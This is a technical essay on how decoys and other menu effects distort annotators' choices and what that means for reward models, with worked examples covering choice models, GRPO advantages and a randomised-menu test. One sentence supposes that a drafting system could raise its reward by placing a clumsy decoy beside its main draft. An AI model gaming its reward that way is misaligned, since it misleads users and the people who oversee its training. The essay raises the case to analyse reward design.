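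Whether 300 words is a normal length depends on who wrote the responses. If three experts wrote them for similar readers, their lengths are useful evidence. If a developer asked one model for a short, a medium and a long answer, the lengths show only what the developer asked for. If several models share a habit of writing too much, the annotator may mistake the habit for what readers want, and the reward model will learn to favour overlong responses.

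Inference can explain much of a context effect, but not all of it. In *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, Zettelmeyer, Prelec and Wernerfelt (1997) asked people where they thought the available products lay on a scale from low price to high quality. From the answers, they calculated how much the menu should have changed people's choices through inference alone. Inference accounted for two thirds of the average context effect and about half of the variation between product categories. There is no reason to expect the same proportion for texts as for these products, but the results make it hard to treat every context effect as a pure mistake.

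### Three policies for a reward model

Suppose again that 45 percent of annotators prefer A to B when they see only those two, and 60 percent do when the menu includes a decoy for A. A developer could keep the menu's influence, average over menus, or try to estimate a value that doesn't depend on the menu. In choosing, the developer can consider that users of a deployed chatbot often see one response, without the alternatives that shaped the annotators' choices.

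Keeping the menu's influence makes little sense in that case, because a user who receives A gets nothing from the decoy that helped A win. Doing so is more reasonable when users also choose from a list, as support agents do when a model drafts several replies. If the list will contain a similar decoy, 60 percent is the better forecast of what they will choose. But that forecast doesn't measure how much they benefit from the choice. A system rewarded whenever an agent picks its main draft could learn to raise its reward by putting a clumsy version of that draft beside it.

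Averaging over menus is easier to do, and varying the other responses at random keeps any one menu from having too much influence. But the average still depends on how the developer assembles the menus. Two developers could hire the same annotators, include decoys in different shares of their menus, and train models that rank A and B differently. Neither model's score would measure how much a user benefits from receiving A alone.

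A menu-free value is closer to what a developer needs for a single response, but annotators' choices don't directly measure it. Even a pair is a menu, so the 45 percent figure may partly reflect how B affects annotators' view of A. Asking about each response separately avoids the comparison but can lose useful evidence, as it did when Rajput and colleagues tried it with Jev.

A reward model that ignored every effect of the menu would also lose facts that annotators learned from it. Suppose a user who takes a prescription medicine asks about a headache. Response A recommends a common painkiller, and B advises asking a pharmacist first. An annotator who sees only these two prefers A because it is more direct. Response C explains, correctly, that the painkiller is dangerous with the user's medicine. After reading C, the annotator prefers B to A. This reversal violates IIA, but the reward model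 should learn from it, because A is just as dangerous to a user who never sees C.

The best target for a system that shows one response is therefore the value a well-informed annotator would give that response by itself. Developers should keep what annotators learn from a third response about the other two, and remove the influence it has merely by being shown with them. To tell these effects apart, they could show new annotators A and B with a note containing the fact from C, but without C itself. If the new annotators also prefer B, the fact explains the change. A clumsy copy of B usually contains no fact to put in the note. The length example is harder, because the relevance of "other answers have about 300 words" depends on where those answers came from.

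### When choices conflict

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), by the economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, proposes a cautious way to judge people's welfare when their choices conflict. They describe each choice by its menu and its frame. The frame includes features, such as the order of the options or the default, that affect what people pick but not what they get. One option is unambiguously better than another if, across all the menus and frames that count, people never choose the other when both are available. If people sometimes choose each over the other, the two options remain unranked.

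Annotators' choices vary too much for "never" to be practical, but a developer could instead ask whether the same response wins a majority on every menu. In the 45 and 60 percent example, A and B would stay unranked. If A won 65 percent of choices in pairs and 80 percent with the decoy, A would rank above B, but its lead could be anywhere from 0.62 to 1.39 in log-odds.

A reward model has to give each response a number, so it can't leave responses unranked. In the first case, the developer could give A and B equal scores, which would leave their odds under the starting policy unchanged. In the second, the developer could use the smaller lead of 0.62. With a penalty weight of 0.1, even that lead multiplies A's odds over B by almost 500, so the policy would still learn the preference, and caution about which response should lead matters much more than caution about the size of the lead.

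Bernheim and Rangel also allow an analyst to exclude choices when there is separate evidence that people misunderstood their options. In the painkiller example, the developer would exclude the choices made from pairs, because those annotators didn't know about the danger. If an experiment showed that a decoy had made annotators overlook an error in the target, the developer would instead exclude the choices made from the longer list.

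Basu Mallik and colleagues note that Salant and Rubinstein define frames more narrowly, as adding no information for a rational evaluation of the options. By that definition, response C is not a frame, while a response's position on the screen usually is. This helps with clear cases, but a developer still has to decide whether a decoy is informative, and Bernheim and Rangel's rule can't determine that. The rule also becomes less useful as menus are added, because new menus can create conflicts that the developer can remove only by excluding some choices.

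### Is there a stable preference to recover?

All three policies assume that annotators have preferences that the menu reveals or distorts. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often untrue. People asked for an opinion may have none but answer anyway, or form one on the spot from whatever seems relevant. They may also answer a different question from the one the developer meant, for example by treating "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant "emotionally supportive". The paper distinguishes such answers from genuine preferences, which should stay much the same over time and across equivalent wordings of the question.

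Annotators were systematically inconsistent in two data sets of human feedback. Removing the highly inconsistent ones changed the majority's verdict on whether a response was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts, and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The choice of annotators therefore matters, but those removed didn't necessarily lack opinions. People with real but unusual or weak opinions may also answer inconsistently, and removing them changes the balance of views.

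The argument is strongest for unfamiliar questions about values. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They also accept that an annotator who chooses A in 75 percent of contexts may have a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible. For such preferences, averaging over menus is easier to justify than searching for one hidden value. But the average would be misleading if the variation came from features that the reward model shouldn't learn, such as the order of presentation.

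*Aligning to Illusions* describes an experiment in which 50 people compared pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants did not report the swap in 91 percent of these cases, and 39 of the 50 reported none of their four swaps. One participant chose a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the swapped-in answer, which described Lucifer as a planet.

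This result shows that an explanation written after a choice is poor evidence of why the annotator made it. The result is weaker evidence that the choice itself was arbitrary. The explanation page showed only one response, with no label to identify it, so an annotator could forget which unfamiliar text they had picked and still choose the same one if they saw the pair again. Some explanations referred to the original response even though the annotator reported no swap. The experimenter made the swaps after the annotators had chosen, so the 91 percent figure doesn't measure how many ordinary labels are wrong.

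The experiment provides no direct evidence about decoys, since every menu was a pair. A decoy experiment measures whether a third option changes a choice, while a choice-blindness experiment measures whether people notice a false report of a choice they have already made. Someone could be easy to fool about past choices but unaffected by decoys, or the reverse. To find out whether the two effects are related, researchers would need to test the same people on repeated pairs, swapped choices and menus with decoys.

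Earlier research gives a stronger reason to think that people construct some preferences. *Aligning to Illusions* cites experiments in which people chose between faces and their choice was then swapped. Those who accepted the rejected face as their choice were later more likely to favour it. Here the measurement may have changed the preference. But context effects usually shift preferences without replacing them. The decoy houses, for example, changed choices by only a few percentage points. If the menu created preferences from nothing, decoys should be able to reverse preferences between options of very different quality as easily as between nearly equal ones.

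### Using a known bias to measure preferences

Even a genuine bias can help reveal what people value. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases in small decision problems and had a robot infer what each person wanted. When the robot had the right model of the bias, it often learned more than it could from a perfectly rational person. All but one of the biases they tested improved the inference at some strength. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses.

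In their driving example, a rational driver behaves the same way whether or not they care about speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they care about speed and stays in lane if they don't, so their short-sightedness reveals their preference. Random variation in choices can help for a similar reason, and the Bradley–Terry model already relies on it. If annotators always chose the response they valued more, their choices would reveal which one was better but not by how much.

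A decoy could help a developer estimate how much an annotator prefers one response to another, even though it biases the choice. Suppose the annotator always chooses the response with the higher value, and a decoy adds exactly 0.6 to B's value. Choosing A without the decoy shows only that A is worth more than B. If the annotator still chooses A when the decoy is present, A's original lead must be greater than 0.6, and if they switch to B, it must be smaller.

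The benefit depends on having the right model. Chan and colleagues found that a robot that treated a biased person as rational but noisy could do worse than one that kept its initial beliefs. A robot that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. The simulations did not include decoys. An annotator's response to a decoy is less predictable than a simulated bias, because it varies between people and often disappears when the options aren't described with numbers.

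Correcting for a decoy effect that is absent introduces an error. If annotators choose B over A by 60 to 40 and no decoy influenced them, B should score 0.41 higher than A. A developer who subtracts a supposed decoy effect of 0.6 would score B 0.19 lower than A and train the policy to favour the response that most annotators rejected.

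## Which choice models drop the assumption, and can they train a language model?

Several choice models relax Luce's rule, and they differ in which patterns of choice they can represent. The more flexible ones need choices from more kinds of menu. In the table, a cycle means that most annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

| Choice model | Similarity effect | Cycles among pairs | Attraction effect |
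|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's rule | No | No | No |
| Nested logit | Yes | No | No |
| Mixed logit | Yes | Yes | No |
| General preference model | No | Yes | No |
| Menu-dependent models | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Nests and mixtures

Nested logit is the smallest change to Luce's rule. The developer sorts similar options into groups called nests and gives each nest a number λ between 0 and 1. A lower λ means the options in the nest share more of their random noise. The strength of a nest is the sum of e^(score/λ) over its options, raised to the power λ. Luce's rule then applies first to choose a nest and again to choose an option within it.

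Suppose the brief response A is alone in one nest, B and a near-copy of B are in another, and all three have a score of 0. The nests have strengths of 1 and 2^λ. When λ is 1, each response gets a third of the choices, as under Luce's rule. When λ is 0.5, A gets 41 percent and the other two get 29 percent each. As λ approaches 0, the shares approach 50, 25 and 25 percent. A reward model of this kind could learn from long lists without penalising the majority's favourite for having near-duplicates, but the developer must know which responses belong in the same nest. This is harder to decide for two answers that give the same advice at different lengths than for red and blue buses.

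Mixed logit needs no nests. It assumes that the population contains several types of annotator, each of whom follows Luce's rule with different scores. If type k makes up a share π_k of the population, then

P(A from M) = sum over k of π_k × P_k(A from M).

Tomlinson and Benson (2020) point out in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* that a mixture over a continuous range of tastes can represent every random utility model. They also note that mixed logit produces context effects only in the pooled data, because each type's own preferences do not depend on the menu. Raheja and Pochhi mention a version of DPO that applies the mixture idea to language models. It uses expectation maximisation, which alternates between estimating how likely each annotator is to belong to each type and refitting the types' preferences.

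*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri and Daskalakis, 2025) studies a correlated probit model, in which the noise in utility is normally distributed and can be correlated between similar responses. The paper proves that pairwise comparisons are not enough to learn these correlations. The probability of choosing one response over another depends on the gap in their average utilities divided by the standard deviation of the difference in their noise, so a small gap with strongly correlated noise can produce the same choice probabilities as a larger gap with independent noise. Choices of the best of three responses are enough to learn the correlations, and the paper gives an efficient way to estimate them.

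Nested logit, mixed logit and correlated probit are all random utility models, so none of them can predict that adding a decoy raises its target's share, however much data they are fitted to.

### Preferences that run in circles

Some reward models still compare responses in pairs but don't give each response a single score. The most direct kind takes both responses as input and predicts which one annotators prefer. Comparing every pair among eight responses this way takes 28 predictions, and a prediction can change when the two responses swap positions in the input.

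Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with a general preference model, which reads each response separately and gives it a list of numbers. In the simplest version, A gets (a₁, a₂), B gets (b₁, b₂), and the log-odds of A over B are

a₁ × b₂ − a₂ × b₁.

Swapping the responses only changes the sign of the result. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Longer lists of numbers add more terms of the same form, and with enough terms the formula can match any set of pairwise probabilities.

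We can picture each pair of numbers as an arrow on a page. Three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, give log-odds of 0.87 for A over B, B over C and C over A, so each of these preferences holds 70 percent of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equally many comparisons of each pair would predict 50 percent for all three. On a test set of cyclic preferences, Zhang and colleagues found that their model was almost always right, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing. Their model also did better on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better response.

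The general preference model also removes the distortion in the earlier example, where a poor response C made A score higher than B. With the values (1, 0) for A, (0.12, 0) for B and (0, 3.48) for C, the model reproduces the annotators' choices in all three pairs (50 percent for A over B, 97 percent for A over C and 60 percent for B over C).

But the formula takes only two responses, so it gives A and B the same log-odds whether annotators saw them alone or beside a decoy. The model therefore drops the product rule, which Luce's rule implies for pairs, without representing any effect of the menu.

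Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that a general preference model with lists of a fixed length can't always represent a cycle together with a response that beats everything in it. With two numbers per response, it never can. Each response is then an arrow in a plane, and it beats the arrows that lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. If one response beats all the others, their arrows must all lie on the same side of its own. Arrows on one side of a line have a consistent ranking, so they can't form a cycle.

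They add an ordinary score to each response, so the log-odds of A over B become s(A) − s(B) plus a cyclic term like the one above. An excellent response can then win through its score while the others still form a cycle. On RewardBench 2, this improved on the earlier models by, for example, 1.23 percent with a small version of Google's Gemma model. Policies trained with it reached a length-adjusted win rate of 44.75 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chatbot answers. That was well above earlier methods, but the training algorithm differed as well as the preference model.

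### A pull for every pair of options

A model can represent a decoy effect only if its scores change with the menu. The most general such model, McFadden's universal logit, gives every option a separate score on every menu. It can fit any pattern of choices, but for ten options it has 4,097 free parameters, compared with nine for Luce's rule. Fitting it to choices from some menus also doesn't help predict choices from others.

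Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, propose a compromise with 89 parameters for ten options. Their context-dependent model assumes that each option on the menu has its own effect on every other option and that these effects add up. Write u(A, Z) for the pull of Z on A, which can be positive or negative. The score of A on menu M is

U(A, M) = sum of u(A, Z) over every other option Z in M,

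and the choice probabilities follow from Luce's formula with these scores:

P(A from M) = e^(U(A, M)) / (sum of e^(U(X, M)) over every X in M).

The model has no separate term for how good A is, because the pulls already include it. A context effect depends on the difference between one option's pulls on two others.

Suppose A and B split 50–50 as a pair. When D is added, the shares are 60 percent for A, 35 for B and 5 for D. On the menu of three, the model's log-odds of A over B are

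[u(A, B) − u(B, A)] + [u(A, D) − u(B, D)].

The first bracket is the log-odds for the pair, which is 0, so the second must equal ln(0.60/0.35), or about 0.54. D's pull on A therefore exceeds its pull on B by 0.54, which is the attraction effect in log-odds. With three options, the model has five free parameters and there are five independent probabilities to fit, one from each of the three pairs and two from the triple. The model would therefore fit any shares perfectly, so a good fit here is no evidence for its assumption that pulls add up.

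Pairwise data alone can't determine the 0.54. Suppose annotators also prefer A to D 90 percent of the time and B to D 64 percent of the time. The A–D pair determines only the difference between D's pull on A and A's pull on D. Raising or lowering both by the same amount changes the predictions for the triple but not for any pair. Each row of this table fits all three pairs exactly.

| D's pull on A | A's pull on D | D's pull on B | Predicted shares of A, B and D |
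|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | −1.10 | 0.29 | 65%, 29%, 5% |
| 0.83 | −1.37 | 0.29 | 60%, 35%, 5% |
| 0.29 | −1.91 | 0.29 | 48%, 48%, 4% |
| −0.25 | −2.45 | 0.29 | 36%, 61%, 3% |

The pairs are equally compatible with a decoy that helps A, has no effect or helps B. Software can still return an answer if it penalises large parameters. The usual penalty on squared values selects the first row, because the two pulls there are equal and opposite. The software would then report an attraction effect of 0.81, even though nobody had ever seen the three responses together.

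Seshadri and colleagues prove that choices from menus of a single size, such as all pairs or all triples, can never identify the model. Two sizes can be enough. With more than three options, for example, choices from every pair and every triple identify all the pulls. A general choice system would need data from every menu.

The number of pulls grows with the square of the number of options, so Seshadri and colleagues also offer a low-rank version. Each option gets two lists of r numbers, one for how it responds to others (t) and one for how it affects them (c). The pull of Z on A is the dot product of t(A) and c(Z). For 10,000 options and r = 5, the low-rank version needs 100,000 numbers instead of almost 100 million.

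Luce's rule is a special case of the context-dependent model, so a developer can test IIA by fitting both models by maximum likelihood and doubling the difference in log-likelihood. If IIA holds and there are enough data, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with n(n − 2) degrees of freedom for n options. In simulations with six options and a 5 percent threshold, the test wrongly rejected IIA slightly less than 5 percent of the time, as intended. A test based on the universal logit rejected it far too often unless the data set was large.

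Seshadri and colleagues then applied the test to surveys of travel around San Francisco, covering 5,029 commuting choices and 3,157 shopping trips. It rejected IIA with a p-value of 10⁻⁷, and the context-dependent model predicted held-out choices better than Luce's rule or mixed logit. However, nobody assigned the menus at random. People without a car, for instance, can't choose to drive alone and may also differ in how they feel about buses. Different travellers facing different menus could produce the same violation without any context effect.

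### When the menu shifts the weights

The pulls belong to particular options, which is a problem for a reward model that has to score responses nobody has seen before. Tomlinson and Benson's linear context logit instead describes options by their features, such as price or length. Write x(A) for the features of A, θ for their basic weights and m for the average features of the menu. The score of A is

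U(A, M) = (θ + W m) · x(A),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The table of numbers W specifies how the menu's average on one feature changes the weight of another. For example, a menu of expensive restaurants might make diners care more about wine and less about quick service. If W is zero, the model reduces to Luce's rule. With d features it has d² + d parameters, regardless of how many options there are.

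Identifying a model with d features requires at least d + 1 menus whose average features don't all lie in a space of fewer than d dimensions. If the two features are brevity and detail, the averages of three menus must form a triangle when plotted. If each of those menus also has three options that form a triangle, the data determine every parameter.

The linear form limits which effects the model can combine. In the earlier example, A scored 8 for brevity and 4 for detail, while B scored 5 and 7, so their average was (6.5, 5.5). Adding a near-copy of B moves the average to (6, 6), and adding the extreme response moves it three times as far in the same direction, to (5, 7). Whatever W is, the extreme response must therefore shift the log-odds of B over A in the same direction as the near-copy does, and three times as much. The model can represent either of the changes in the example but not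 both, because the near-copy lowered B's log-odds by 0.69 and the extreme response raised them by 0.59.

On pairs, part of W is also impossible to distinguish from a different scoring rule. If length is the only feature, the log-odds for responses of lengths x and y are

θ(x − y) + (W/2)(x² − y²).

A Bradley–Terry model that scores a response of length x as θx + (W/2)x² gives exactly the same log-odds. The apparent effect of the menu may therefore just mean that annotators prefer longer responses up to a point. A neural reward model can already learn such curved scores.

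Tomlinson and Benson tested the model on seven data sets of ordinary choices and 13 of new connections in social networks. It fitted significantly better than Luce's rule on four of the ordinary-choice data sets and all 13 network data sets. One of those four contained only pairs, so nonlinear scores could explain that result, but the other three had menus of more than two options.

| Choices | Options per menu | Increase in the typical probability given to the actual choice |
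|---|---|---|
| 4,654 choices of hypothetical cars | Up to 6 | 15% |
| 5,000 choices of sushi | 10 | 1% |
| 276,593 hotel bookings | Up to 38 | 0.7% |

"Typical" in these figures means the geometric mean over all choices. On held-out data, predictions improved significantly for cars and hotels but not for sushi. According to the fitted model, for example, people chose more expensive hotels when the hotels on offer had more stars. Tomlinson and Benson describe their findings as correlations, and this one may have arisen because people who want luxury search in ways that bring up luxurious hotels.

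Differences between people sometimes mattered more than which options were offered. On data from MathOverflow, a forum for mathematicians, mixed logit improved the log-likelihood about three times as much as the linear context logit did. Combining features of both models improved it further.

### Neural networks that read the whole menu

Neural networks can learn more complicated effects of the menu. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a series of such models, including several recent ones built on the transformer, the architecture behind language models. The paper's own network converts each option's features into a vector, averages information from these vectors across the menu, and uses the averages to adjust each option's vector before scoring it. In the basic version, one round of adjustment captures how single options affect each other, and a second captures how two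 options jointly affect a third.

Joint effects matter for the compromise effect because whether an option is in the middle depends on two other options at once. The context-dependent model of Seshadri and colleagues can reproduce a compromise effect for a middle option B on one menu. But in that model the extreme option has the same effect on B's utility even on menus where B is no longer in the middle.

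DeepHalo predicted choices slightly better than earlier networks, as measured by average loss per choice on held-out data from 81,086 trips in London and 275,609 hotel bookings.

| Model | Uses the rest of the menu? | London trips | Hotel bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | No | 0.864 | 2.624 |
| RUMnet | No | 0.683 | 2.578 |
| TCNet | Yes | 0.649 | 2.534 |
| DeepHalo | Yes | 0.643 | 2.526 |

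RUMnet, a neural version of a random utility model, achieves about four fifths of DeepHalo's improvement on the London trips and about half on the hotel bookings. A large part of the gain therefore came from flexible scoring and varied tastes, not menu effects. On the San Francisco shopping trips, limiting DeepHalo to effects of at most two other options barely changed its fit (a loss of 1.534 instead of 1.533), so more complicated interactions seem to add little.

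A developer could feed a language model's internal representation of each response into such a network in place of a hotel's price and star rating. These experiments covered only travel, hotels and simulated choices, so they don't show whether that would help.

### Reward models and judges that read responses together

Some language-model developers already use reward signals that depend on the other responses, usually to stabilise training rather than to model decoys. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) describes a method in which a judge ranks all the responses in a group, and the ranks become evenly spaced rewards from 1 for the best to −1 for the worst. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on its language model, describes averaging each response's scores from two matches, then adding a length adjustment that favours responses shorter than others in the group. The same answer can therefore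 earn a higher reward among long answers than among short ones.

In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a ranking reward model that takes four responses together and predicts their order. For tasks whose answers a program can't check, the four ranks become rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. During training, the policy generates eight responses to each prompt, and the reward model ranks them in two groups of four.

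They trained a small model from the Qwen family and tested it on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks.

| Reward used in training | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70.1 |
| Separate scores from Skywork's reward model | 72.9 |
| Ranks based on those scores | 73.6 |
| Separate scores from the URM reward model | 73.1 |
| Ranks based on those scores | 74.7 |
| Ranks from the model that reads four responses together | 81.3 |

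Converting separate scores into ranks helped a little, and the ranking reward model helped much more. But the ranking model was trained on different data from the other two reward models. The table doesn't include a model that was trained on the same data as the ranking model but scores responses separately, so the large gain could come from the data.

The training labels also make it hard to draw conclusions about context effects. When two responses were equally correct, Niu and colleagues mostly ordered them by the scores of a reward model that reads each response alone. The other responses being compared therefore had no new influence on these labels, although the labels could reflect whatever the reward model had learned from its own annotators. A model can thus benefit from reading responses together without learning anything about decoys.

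Li, Shi and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (November 2026). They trained versions of one small language model on the same examples to choose tools, web page elements and other actions. Some versions scored each candidate alone, while others read all the candidates in a single prompt. The table shows the best result for each approach.

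| Task | Scored separately | Read together |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool (MetaTool, overall) | 80.8% | 85.2% |
| Choosing a function (BFCL) | 91.1% | 93.4% |
| Choosing a web element from up to 16 | 23.2% | 26.3% |
| Choosing a candidate (Open-Jev) | 62.6% | 41.6% |

Neither approach was consistently better. The large loss on Open-Jev may partly reflect position bias, because the versions that read the candidates together had to answer with an option's letter. A third approach encoded each candidate separately and then compared the results with a small added network. It did about as well as separate scoring, so comparing candidates didn't help much by itself.

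Li and colleagues also built a task that separate scoring can't solve, in which the model has to choose the tool with the median fee. Among fees of 10, 20 and 30, the answer is 20, but if 5 replaces 30, the answer is 10. A fixed score for each tool can't rank 20 above 10 in the first set and below it in the second. After ordinary training, a model that read all the tools together was right only 36 percent of the time on fees and descriptions it hadn't seen in training. When 10 percent of its training examples required comparisons, its accuracy rose to 81 percent.

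A reward model that receives all the candidate responses together may therefore still score each one as if the others weren't there, unless comparing them helps it fit the training data. Li and colleagues tested only one model, with 2 billion parameters, on tasks that have correct answers. Their results don't show whether joint scoring would predict annotators' preferences between good responses more accurately.

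### A policy writes one response at a time

Even an accurate menu-dependent model can't directly replace an ordinary reward model, because its score for a response depends on the menu, and a policy answering a user produces a single response with no menu. The same problem arises in DPO, because the policy's probability of writing a response doesn't depend on which other responses an annotator might see.

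The developer could reward the policy for beating a fixed reference set, but the choice of reference then influences what the policy learns. In the example with A, B and D, A and B each win half the time against a reference response as good as B. Against D, A wins 90 percent of the time and B only 64 percent. With the win probability as the reward and a penalty weight of 0.1, the best policy would multiply A's odds over B by e^(0.26/0.1), or about 13, although annotators like the two equally.

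The developer could instead average each response's score over many menus, but would still have to choose the menus. If they contain the policy's own responses, they change during training, so the same response can receive different rewards at different times. Averaging also takes more computation, since scoring eight responses on ten menus each requires 80 evaluations instead of eight.

A third approach trains the policy to win comparisons against another policy that is trying to beat it. The goal is

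max over π of min over π′ of P(a response from π beats a response from π′).

The solution is the maximal lottery described earlier. If A, B and C beat each other in a cycle with equal strength, the policy should produce each a third of the time. In the example with A, B and D, any mixture of A and B is a solution, so D no longer gives A an advantage. Zhang et al. and Huang et al. both train policies with such objectives. These objectives don't need a single score, but they use only pairwise comparisons. If a decoy influenced the annotators' choices between A and B, the win probabilities still reflect it.

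### Comparing rewards within a group is different

Much current training already compares responses in groups, which can look like a menu-dependent reward. GRPO has the policy write several responses to a prompt, scores them, and converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), for example, a judge answers yes-or-no questions about each response, and the answers determine a score between 0 and 1. The judge considers each response alone, so the other responses in the group affect only how the formula converts its score into an advantage.

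Suppose A scores 0.8, B scores 0.6, and the other two responses in the group score 0.7 and 0.5. A's advantage is 1.34 and B's is −0.45. If a response scoring 0.1 replaces the one scoring 0.5, A's advantage falls to 0.93 and B's rises to 0.19. Training now makes the policy more likely to write B instead of less likely, and the gap between the two advantages shrinks by more than half.

But no third response can reverse the order of A and B, or separate them if their scores are equal, because the formula subtracts the same average from both and divides both by the same positive number. When a judge reads the whole group, a decoy can also change which of the two the judge ranks higher. Rank-based rewards depend on the group even if the judge is consistent. With four responses and evenly spaced rewards from 1 to −1, A leads B by 0.67 if they take the first two places and by 1.33 if one other response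 comes between them.

### A test with randomised menus

Before building a menu-dependent model, a developer can test whether annotators violate IIA. The test needs prompts with two responses, A and B, that annotators choose about equally often. For each prompt, the developer adds a third response and randomly assigns annotators to one of two mirrored menus.

| Third response on one menu | Third response on the other | Effect tested |
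|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse version of A | Slightly worse version of B | Attraction |
| Equally good rewording of A | Equally good rewording of B | Similarity |
| More extreme response on A's side | More extreme response on B's side | Compromise |

Under IIA, the odds of A over B are the same on both menus in each row. An attraction or compromise effect would raise those odds on the first menu, and a similarity effect would lower them. Both menus have three responses, so menu length can't explain a difference. The developer should also balance the order of the responses and avoid showing the same annotator both menus for a prompt. The developer can use a separate set of pairs to check that each intended decoy loses nearly always to its target and less often to the competitor.

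Mirrored menus also reduce the number of choices the test needs. When A and B are about equally popular, the log-odds estimated from n choices have a variance of about 4/n, so the difference between two menus with n choices each has a variance of about 8/n. The true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent threshold. If each decoy shifts the log-odds by 0.2, as in the experiment with photographs of houses, the mirrored menus differ by 0.4, and about 390 choices of A or B on each menu are enough. Comparing one decoy menu with the plain pair would take about 1,570 choices on each.

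These choices should cover many prompts, because a single pair of responses may be unusual. The analysis can give each prompt its own baseline for A against B and estimate one shift for each row of the table, shared across prompts. Running Seshadri and colleagues' likelihood-ratio test separately on each prompt would work less well, because the test needs many choices per prompt to be reliable. The developer should also include some A–B pairs with no third response, because the mirrored menus can't show whether the target gets a larger share with a decoy than without one.

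The developer should decide before the test how large an effect would matter, because a low penalty weight magnifies small shifts in the scores. If the test rules out effects that large, these effects give no reason to replace the Bradley–Terry model. If only rewordings change the odds, nested or mixed logit may be enough, or the developer can remove near-duplicates from the lists.

If decoys change the odds and the chatbot shows only one answer, collecting isolated pairs is an easier remedy than fitting a menu-dependent model. A menu-dependent model makes more sense when users choose from several drafts. The developer could then fit one on some prompts and check whether it predicts choices on the rest better than Luce's rule does.
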